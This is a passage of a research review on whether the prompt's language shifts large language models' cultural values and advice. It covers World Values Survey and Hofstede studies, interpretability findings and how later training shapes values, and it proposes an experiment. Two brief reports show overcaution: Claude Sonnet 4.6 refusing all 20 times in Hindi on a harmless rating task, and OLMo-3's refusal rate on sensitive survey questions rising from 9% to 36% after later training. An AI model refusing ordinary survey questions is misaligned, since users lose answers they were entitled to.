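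Some local references, such as advice to ask a senior uncle to mediate, are also interdependent recommendations, so removing every local reference would remove part of what the study is meant to measure. It may work better to have native speakers write down the advice in each answer as one plain sentence, and then score only that sentence.

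## Prompt language against a stated country in value questionnaires

Survey organisations have asked thousands of people in many countries the same questions about values. Researchers can give a model those questions to see whether changing only the language brings the model's answers closer to those of people who speak that language, which most of the advice experiments couldn't test.

### Sixty-three questions in eleven languages

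In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) gave ten models 39 questions from the World Values Survey and all 24 from Hofstede's Values Survey Module. The Hofstede questionnaire is shorter and produces six scores for each country, including one for individualism. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each language stood for one country, with Arabic standing for Egypt, Portuguese for Brazil and English for the United States. Native speakers corrected the translations.

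The results compare three versions of each question:

- In the local language, from the perspective of "a human".
- In the local language, from the perspective of, say, a Turkish person.
- In English, from the perspective of a Turkish person.

The last two are persona prompts, so the study doesn't show what happens when a user merely mentions being Turkish. A fourth version gave no perspective, and the models kept switching between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté left that version out of their comparisons.

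The measure of agreement was the correlation between a model's average answers to 23 World Values Survey questions and a country's average answers. A correlation of 1 means the high and low answers fall on the same questions, and 0 means no relation. The measure ignores the overall level, so a model that was two points more permissive than Egyptians on every question would still score 1.

The table shows the correlations averaged over the ten models. The first column of numbers uses the English default, meaning the English answers given simply as "a human".

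| Compared with people in | English, no country | Own language, no country | Own language, persona | English, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
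| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Prompt language alone helps a little, raising the average correlation by 0.09, about half as much as an English persona does. For India, it works slightly better than the persona. But the answers in Hindi still correlate at only 0.25 with Indians' answers, compared with 0.70 with Americans'. The answers in Chinese correlate more with Germans' answers (0.81) than with those of people in China (0.38).

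Using the local language and a persona together is barely better than using the persona in English. It is worse on a second measure, the correlation between the model's answers and people's answers across the eleven countries, calculated separately for each question. For the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation is 0.23 with the local language alone, 0.38 with both and 0.44 with the persona in English. For the six Hofstede scores, the corresponding figures are 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53.

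The language of the question has an uneven effect on the models' ratings of religion's importance. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), they average 2.79 in English. Asking in Arabic lowers this to 1.89, about halfway to the Egyptian average of 1.03. Asking in Hindi lowers it only to 2.70, while Indians average 1.56. When prompted in English with an Egyptian persona, the models average 1.08. With an Indian persona, they average 1.27, rating religion as more important than Indians do.

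Prompt language changes the models' individualism scores very little. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the maximum, the models average 0.30 in English, 0.29 in Hindi and 0.19 in Chinese. Prompting them in English with a persona lowers the average to 0.03 for an Indian persona and −0.03 for a Chinese one.

### Is the cluster an "English default"?

With almost every language and persona, the models' answers were on average closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. When only the prompt language varied, the average correlations for these four countries ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, and Brazil was next at 0.35. The exception was the Arab persona used for Egypt. When this persona was given in English, the answers were closer to those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) than to those of Egyptians (0.48). The answers were also closest to those of Iranians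 and Turks when the persona was given in Arabic.

The Hindi and Chinese results suggest that much of the models' English default persists in other languages. Directly correlating the Hindi answers with the English ones would be a better test, and the data are public.

The English answers fit Germans and the Dutch (0.81 each) almost as well as Americans (0.82), so the term doesn't mean "the values of English speakers". People in the four countries also answer much alike, so a model that resembles one group will resemble the others. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) similarly found that models' English answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's sample contains only one English-speaking country, so it can't separate the two groups.

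Japan's place in the cluster is a reason not to call the cluster individualist either. Hofstede's individualism score for Japan is 46, slightly below India's 48 and about half the American 91. Ten of the 23 questions are about whether things like divorce, abortion and casual sex can be justified, and none is about what people owe their parents. The four countries are comparatively secular and permissive, and that seems to be what the models share with them. On some questions the models are more permissive than Americans. When prompted for the United States, they rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 9.93 out of 10, while Americans average 6.50 and the Dutch 9.03.

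The questions closest to family advice didn't count towards the correlations, because the answers to most of them varied too little between countries. In these questions, respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home. The table covers two of these qualities and shows how often people, and models prompted for their country, chose each one.

| Country | Independence, people | Independence, models | Obedience, people | Obedience, models |
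|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 72% | 6% | 11% |
| India | 58% | 25% | 22% | 5% |
| United States | 55% | 94% | 20% | 1% |
| Brazil | 27% | 83% | 43% | 5% |
| Egypt | 14% | 43% | 56% | 11% |

For Brazil and Egypt, the models favour independence more than people there do, as an individualist default would predict. For India, they choose independence less than half as often as Indians do, which looks more like a stereotype. People in China choose independence more often than Americans do, so a model that shifted towards obedience when prompted in Chinese would move away from its users' views.

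### DeepSeek and GPT on four questions about an ideal job

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to two DeepSeek models and four GPT models in English and simplified Chinese. The models answered as "an average person", an average person from China or one from the United States. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

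The individualism score depends on only four of the 24 questions. They ask how important certain things are in an ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of little or no importance):

individualism = 35 × (job security − time for personal life) + 35 × (a job that family and friends respect − interesting work) + constant

A high score therefore means that free time and interesting work matter more than security and other people's respect. If the average answer to one question moves by one step, the score changes by 35 points.

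| Model | English | Chinese | English, from China | Chinese, from China | English, from US | Chinese, from US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52 | 43 | 34 | 47 | 54 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 52 | 47 | 45 | 82 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 94 | 43 | 62 | 52 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 82 | −6 | 48 | 87 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 103 | 10 | 97 | 55 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104 | 64 | 43 | 59 | 106 | 90 |
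| Average | 79 | 73 | 28 | 60 | 72 | 78 |

Switching the prompt to Chinese lowered the score in four models and raised it in two, for an average drop of 6 points. The Chinese persona lowered the score in all six models, by 51 points on average, when the prompt was in English. It had much less effect when the prompt was in Chinese, and almost none in DeepSeek-V3.

Small differences in the table mean little. Each score comes from 20 runs, so DeepSeek-V3's 7-point rise in Chinese amounts to four of its 80 answers moving by one step. Luther and Brown also set the temperature to 2, double the usual default.

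The constant makes it hard to compare the scores with Hofstede's published figures of 91 for the United States and 20 for China. Luther and Brown chose it so that the lowest and highest scores in their own results, −6 and 106, would centre on 50. Adding another model with a more extreme score would have shifted every number in the table, though not the differences between columns. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté avoided absolute comparisons on the Hofstede scores for a similar reason. Luther and Brown's main conclusion, that even DeepSeek's models are closer to the United States than to China, relies on such comparisons across all six scores.

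### Newer models and a stated country

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models on 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. They also separated three ways of mentioning a country: saying that the user comes from there, having the model answer as someone from there, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. For prompts that changed only the language, they compared the model's answers with those of everyone interviewed in that language, which is a better comparison than a single country's average.

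The gap between a model's answer and people's answers can range from 0 to 1. The English answers started with average gaps of 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap, so a minus sign means the model's answers moved further from those of the people it was supposed to resemble.

| Model | Language alone | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
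| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved the answers by an average of 0.105 to 0.137, but on the whole not towards those of the language's speakers. Stating the user's country worked slightly better than changing the language in every model, which fits the larger effect of country labels in the ten dilemmas. Asking for a prediction worked best in three of the four models, so these models can evidently estimate local opinion better than their ordinary answers suggest.

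The gap can't normally reach zero, because it compares one answer with a whole population. If half the people agree with a statement and half disagree, no single answer will fit them all. The gap also counts differences in level, which correlations ignore. That may be why Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a modest benefit from language and Wedgwood and colleagues found practically none, though the two studies also used different models.

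Political writing shows a similar pattern. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages. The language affected where the neutral passages fell between the two sides about five times as much as the model did. But the differences between languages matched cultural values no better than chance. The prompts were translated only once, so some of the effect may come from the wording of the translation.

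An informal 2026 test suggests that the effect of prompt language depends on the topic. Two sizes of GPT-5.4 and two Claude 4.6 models, Opus and Sonnet, rated how important and positive various things are for society, from 0 to 100. Arabic prompts generally lowered the ratings of premarital sex, homosexuality and abortion and raised those of religion, while gender equality and democracy moved comparatively little. Each average came from 20 answers to the same prompt, which reduces random variation, but a bad translation could still skew the result. Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi. The ratings moved in a plausible direction, but the test didn't compare them with those of Arabic speakers, so it doesn't show that Arabic prompts brought the models closer to Arabic speakers' views.

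### An early test with requests for advice

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2025, first released in 2024), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues also compared models' answers with Hofstede's scores, but they asked the models for advice. They wrote 50 dilemmas for each of five values and gave them to five models, either in one of 36 languages or in English with a persona "proudly and thoroughly" from the country. They left out Spanish and Arabic because each is the majority language of more than a dozen countries with different values.

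In one dilemma about individualism, a medicine protects the user's immunocompromised family from infection but gives the user constant nausea and migraines. The model must choose between continuing the medicine, which counts as collectivist, and stopping it, which counts as individualist.

The table shows how closely the share of individualist choices followed the countries' individualism scores.

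| Model | Persona in English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Command R+ | 0.46 | −0.13 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Prompt language worked about as well as a persona for the two GPT models but barely helped the other three. Kharchenko and colleagues report only one significant match, a correlation of 0.71 for GPT-4o in widely used languages. With at least 50 combinations of model, value and method, chance would produce two or three significant results. But their table marks nearly every correlation as significant, even those of 0.05. A correlation that small cannot be significant with 36 countries, so the calculation presumably treated every answer as independent.

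Later results for GPT-4o conflict. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that the model's individualism scores closely followed the countries' scores (0.79) when only the prompt's language pointed to a country. But Luther and Brown, using the same questionnaire, found GPT-4o much more individualist in Chinese than in English. No later study has shown that prompting in a language reliably brings models in general closer to the values of its speakers.

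Kharchenko and colleagues judged the models against revised Hofstede scores, which lower the United States from 91 to 60 on individualism, about the same as Japan. They therefore count it as a mistake that the models gave collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States, although the same advice would look correct under the older scores.

### Why a rating and a piece of advice can differ

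A model's answers to a value questionnaire may not show whether its advice changes with the language. Suppose a woman writes, in Hindi or in English, that her husband takes her salary, that she wants to leave him, and that she has two children and nowhere to go. On a questionnaire, the model might rate how justifiable divorce is at 7 out of 10 in English and 5 in Hindi, yet still advise her in both languages to open an account in her own name, see a lawyer and find somewhere safe to stay. It could also rate divorce at 6 in both languages but send her to a counsellor in English and to her parents in Hindi.

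The rating concerns divorce in general, but advice to a woman considering divorce depends on her money, children and safety, and on what she already wants. Advice can also offer options that a scale or a forced choice excludes. For example, someone made ill by a medicine should probably ask a doctor about a different one, but Kharchenko and colleagues' two choices don't include that option.

The wording of a questionnaire can also distort its results. *LKValues* (2026) found in a Sri Lankan pilot that many people rated "political freedom" as not very important but supported it more strongly when a question described a situation. They probably gave low ratings because the term was unfamiliar, not because they rejected the idea. A translated value word could distort a model's answers in the same way.

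Other studies also find gaps between what models endorse and what they choose. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a direct comparison of stated and revealed preferences that found substantial differences, and *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) provides 132 scenarios for measuring such gaps. Giving a model a persona doesn't necessarily close the gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models were worse at choosing the action that fitted a value when they played someone who held that value than when they were only asked to identify the action.

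The difference is clearest in Hindi. On Hofstede's questions about an ideal job, the models' individualism score was almost the same in Hindi (0.29) as in English (0.30). In Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, Hindi lowered the advice score by more than a point on a five-point scale, further than any other language did. The studies tested different models, but they also asked about different subjects. A model's preference for interesting work over a secure job is weak evidence of how it would advise someone deciding whether to leave ageing parents for a job abroad.

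## Why a model may keep to an English default in other languages

Suppose the eldest child asks in Hindi whether to take the job abroad, and calls staying with their parents their *farz*, or duty. Culture could affect the answer at several points. The model may have learned from Hindi text what people usually say about *farz*. As it reads the question, it turns the word into an internal pattern, which it may also use for the English word "duty". Later training, perhaps mostly on English examples, has taught it what a good answer looks like. Finally, it words the advice in Hindi, and can be blunt or respectful about leaving one's parents.

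### How much text each language contributes

A model first learns by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. The anthropologist Gareth Barkin, writing in Asia Times, reports that about 89.7% of Llama 2's training text was English, that only about 5% of Llama 3's was non-English, and that Arabic makes up less than 1% of large training datasets. Some developers have used more balanced mixtures, such as the one for BLOOM, an older open model, in which about 70% of the text was in languages other than English. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish such figures.

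When a friend of Barkin's asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a family dispute, it replied fluently but told him to put his own preferences first and to consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin thinks the dominance of American text in the training data explains this advice. The explanation is plausible, since a model trained on far more American advice than Indonesian advice has little other material to draw on. There is some evidence of this kind for food and clothing. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traced what one open model, OLMo-7B, wrote about 110 cultures back to its training text. The model produced more culture-specific items for cultures that appeared often in the text, and none for some rare ones.

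However, more text from a culture doesn't seem to be enough to change a model's values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) used ten survey questions in English and found that AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, was no closer to Arab values. Three Qwen2.5 models, trained on a lot of Chinese text, all gave answers that stressed self-expression, as Western populations do. But a model could have learned Arab views from Arabic text and express them only in Arabic, so the result is weak evidence of what Arabic speakers get.

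### Concepts shared between languages

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the text into a new set of numbers, and the last layer converts its numbers into a probability for every possible next word. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied that final conversion to the middle layers of Llama 2, a technique known as the logit lens. When the model was about to produce a word in another language, the middle layers often gave the English word a high probability first. For instance, before the model produced the Chinese word for "flower", a middle layer might give the highest probability to the English word "flower".

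This became the basis for the idea that models "think in English". In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found the same pattern in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, mainly for words that carry a lot of meaning. They also tried steering, which adds numbers to a model's internal state to change its output in a chosen way. Steering worked better when they calculated those numbers from English text, even if the model was reading and writing another language.

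The logit lens can exaggerate the role of English because it maps every internal state to a word. A concept that belongs to no particular language will look English if the nearest word is English. Llama 2 was also an extreme case because so much of its training text was English.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided both problems by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They broke the models' internal activity down into features, patterns that respond to a particular kind of content, and measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages:

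multilingual score = −(sum over languages of p × log p) / log 5

Here p is the share of a feature's activity that comes from each language. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern. So a model can share concepts across languages without going through English, although one trained mostly on English may still lean towards it. Harrasse and colleagues could also switch the output language by changing a few features in the last layers. That fits an account that *When Meanings Meet* (2026) attributes to several recent studies, in which the model maps the question to shared concepts, works with those, and then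 maps the result to the output language.

The measured degree of sharing between languages depends on the measure used. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, applied four measures to 21 models. The multilingual XGLM-4.5B and the mostly English OPT-6.7B both scored 0.03 on one measure. They scored 0.44 and 0.15 on another, which is based on whether a word's closest neighbours inside the model include words from other languages.

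Holmström and colleagues also trained each model further on English examples of tasks such as reading comprehension, then tested it in other languages. Models whose languages overlapped more on the second measure did better (a rank correlation of 0.90), so shared concepts seem to help English training carry over into other languages. These tasks had correct answers, however, so the result may not hold for values.

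Influence can also run from other languages into English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed only in their training text, some on English alone and some on English plus one other language. They then measured where 1,000 English concepts, including family and kinship terms, fell along 50 contrasts such as individual versus collective. Learning a second language shifted the English concepts more than they varied by chance between English-only models, and the same concept could shift in opposite directions depending on the second language. The eight languages did not include Hindi or Arabic. The study measured only the models' internal states, so nobody knows whether these shifts would change the advice a model gives.

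### "This" and "that" in Chinese

The study of "this" and "that" mentioned earlier, *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, suggests what an English pattern in fluent Chinese might look like. It asked 320 people and five models to imagine two people at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit near each person and one in the middle. One person says "Eat this plate of fruit" or "Eat that plate of fruit", and the question is which plates are left.

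When the other person said "this", 86% of Chinese speakers took it to mean the plate near that person, compared with 62.5% of English speakers. Over a third of the English speakers answered from their own position instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor at switching viewpoint in both languages. In Chinese, its answers fitted the speaker's position 68% of the time when it was the speaker, but only 40% of the time when the other person was, a drop that Chinese speakers did not show. In English, the model's figures were 64% and 40%.

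The study suggests that the models may be reasoning in an English-oriented way even in Chinese. But taking another person's viewpoint adds a step to the puzzle, so the drop could just reflect difficulty. The models also often answered that all three plates were left, which almost no human did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Chinese answers differed from both those of Chinese speakers and its own English ones. When the other person said "this", it gave the most common human answer 48% of the time in English and never in Chinese.

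### Why a shared idea of duty doesn't settle the advice

Even if *farz* and "duty" led to exactly the same internal pattern, the advice could still differ. The pattern might represent the parents' claim on the eldest child, but other words in the question, the language itself and later training can all affect how much weight the model gives that claim against the job.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found a gap of this kind. Models' moral judgments differed systematically between languages, though their reasoning was more alike and drew on largely the same ethical frameworks. (Hindi was an exception, as the one language in which utilitarian reasoning didn't dominate.)

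A model can also explain a concept's local meaning but fail to apply it. Barkin asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the Indonesian word *malu*, which is often translated as "shame" but also covers an awareness of one's place among other people. The models mentioned this social side when asked for a definition, but when the word came up in a situation, they treated it as a private feeling to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building. Similarly, a model might explain *farz* well but then offer the eldest child tips for coping with guilt.

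Language and culture may be partly separate inside a model. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a method for telling apart the units that respond to a culture and those that respond to a language. If so, a question in Hindi could activate what the model uses to write good Hindi without activating much of what it has learned about Indian families.

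### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then often train it on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). The comparisons may come from human raters or from another model applying written principles.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The example answers had a large and early effect. Training the smaller Llama on real conversations between users and GPT-3.5 raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on a set of artificial instructions raised that share by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15. Both runs started from the same model, so the examples must have caused the difference.

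Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference training rarely does much to change the values a model already has, because the better and worse answers in each pair usually express nearly the same values. "Rarely" is a bit strong, since one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. But their explanation limits Jeripity Venkata's suggestion that raters from individualist societies reward answers that affirm autonomy, because raters can only do so if the answers they compare differ in that respect. If both answers tell the eldest child to take the job, the model can't learn from the ratings to put the parents first, wherever the raters live.

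Later training doesn't always make models favour the individual. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models choose, before and after instruction training, between a local custom and a personal preference, such as waiting for the host at a meal in India or starting while the food is hot. After training, Llama 3.1 moved strongly towards personal preference and Qwen 3 slightly, while Mistral and DeepSeek moved towards the custom. Borah and colleagues link these shifts to the developers' stated training goals, but this is a guess. All the prompts were in English, and most of the customs matter much less than caring for one's parents.

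*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It found that the later stages of training mainly changed how often a model answered. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final stage, OLMo-3 32B's refusal rate on the most sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36%. The answers it did give agreed slightly better with the surveys, rising from 0.60 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

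Zahraei and colleagues also found that asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered agreement in nearly all of their 26 models, including those specialised in Arabic. The average drop was 0.05, or 0.15 points on a question with answers from 1 to 4. The researchers can't tell whether the models understood the culture less well in those languages or only understood the questions less well.

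#### English training that reaches other languages

The most direct evidence that English training affects values in other languages comes from *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026). It fine-tuned models that had already been through training meant to instil compassion, using English examples of either coding or helpful answers. Only the helpfulness examples weakened the compassion. The same difference appeared on 84 test items in other languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, although none of the fine-tuning was in those languages.

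A process like this could carry an English default into Hindi advice. The study's explanation is that helpfulness training overwrites moral reasoning in concepts that all the languages share. The study measured the carry-over between languages, and the result fits the theory of shared concepts very well, but that fit doesn't prove the explanation.

Cultural closeness may not determine which other languages benefit when a model is trained in one. In *MET* (2026), training on moral reasoning in Korean improved results by 2.1 points in Hindi, which has the same basic word order, and training in Hindi also improved results in Korean. Training in Chinese improved Korean results by only 0.8 points, although the two cultures share a Confucian heritage. These differences are small, but if they hold up, a developer who wants better advice in Korean can't assume that Chinese examples will help most.

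Deliberate cultural training can also move a model towards local values. *CulFiT* (2025) reports that such training brought models' answers to Hofstede's questionnaire closer to national scores, reducing the distance by 23% for Llama 3.1 and 11% for Qwen2.5. A model's default therefore depends on later training as well as on the pretraining text.

None of these studies tested models' personal advice in several languages both before and after later training. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) suggests that models get their values mainly from later training, but doesn't test this.

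### Two untested explanations for Claude and Gemini

Jeripity Venkata attributes Claude's individualist scores partly to Anthropic's written principles, which he says encode individual autonomy, and Gemini's lower scores to its broader multilingual training, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

The first explanation doesn't account for GPT-5.4, which scored almost exactly the same as Claude although OpenAI didn't train it on Anthropic's principles. Those principles could still have contributed to Claude's score, but something else can evidently produce the same result. The principles also don't explain by themselves why Claude's advice changes with the language, because Anthropic says its constitution doesn't specify how values should vary between languages.

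Anthropic doesn't know which properties of its training data cause the differences in tone it found. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that the kind of text may also matter, for example if a language is overrepresented in professional writing. If the first suggestion is right, Claude's advice should differ most from its English default in the languages with the least data. Anthropic could check this, but outsiders can't without knowing how much data each language has.

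Gemini's multilingual data might well make its advice less individualist overall. But if Gemini had learned local norms from that data, its advice should also have become more collectivist in the user's own language. With the country stated, Gemini's advice became slightly more individualist in that language, while Claude's became more collectivist.

### How the same causes can have different effects

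Opposite results like these don't require opposite causes. Suppose, very roughly, that a model's Hindi advice is a mixture of its English default and the advice in the Hindi text it has read:

Hindi advice = w × English default + (1 − w) × advice in Hindi text

The weight w would be high if later training had thoroughly extended the default to Hindi. If the default is 4.2 on the judges' scale and the Hindi text averages 2.8, a model with w = 0.9 gives advice that scores 4.06, and one with w = 0.4 gives advice that scores 3.36. A user would notice the second model's shift from the default but hardly the first's, though both models were trained on the same text.

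The advice could even become more individualist in Hindi if, for example, a developer collected Hindi example answers from young professionals in Mumbai who think the eldest child should move away. The model could also become more deferential in Hindi and side with a user who wants to move away, which would hide the influence of the Hindi text.

### An experiment that could find the cause

Researchers could find out which cause matters by training the models themselves. They would take an open model that has only been pretrained and continue its pretraining with either a little or a lot of Hindi text, keeping the total amount of text the same. They would then train separate copies of each version on one of three sets of example answers to personal questions: English answers, the same answers translated into Hindi, or answers written by Hindi speakers. Training each of the six combinations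 three times, for 18 models in total, would show how much the results vary by chance.

All the models would get dilemmas like the eldest child's in both languages, before and after training on the example answers. Before that training, a model often doesn't answer questions properly, so it would be better to compare the probabilities it gives to two prepared answers, one for going and one for staying.

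If a model reads a Hindi question but reasons in English before it answers, an English default might enter during the reasoning. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most studies mix up the effects of the question's language and the reasoning language. The researchers should therefore also vary the reasoning language separately from the languages of the question and the reply.

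| Possible cause | What the experiment would show |
|---|---|
| Too little Hindi text | More Hindi text changes the Hindi advice even before later training |
| English example answers | Hindi and English advice differ at first, then become more alike after training on English answers |
| Reasoning in English | The advice changes when the model reasons in Hindi, though the question and reply stay in Hindi |
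| English-centred concepts | Steering calculated from English text changes Hindi advice more than steering calculated from Hindi text |

The steering test is feasible with existing methods. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used steering to change three open models' choices in everyday dilemmas. Some models were much easier to steer than others, and steering one cultural value often shifted another. Steering a model towards family duty might therefore also make its advice more religious, so anyone running the test would need to check whether other values had changed.

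The results would apply most directly to the models in the experiment. Claude, GPT and Gemini have had much more training, and their developers only partly describe what kinds. Only those developers could run the same comparison on them.
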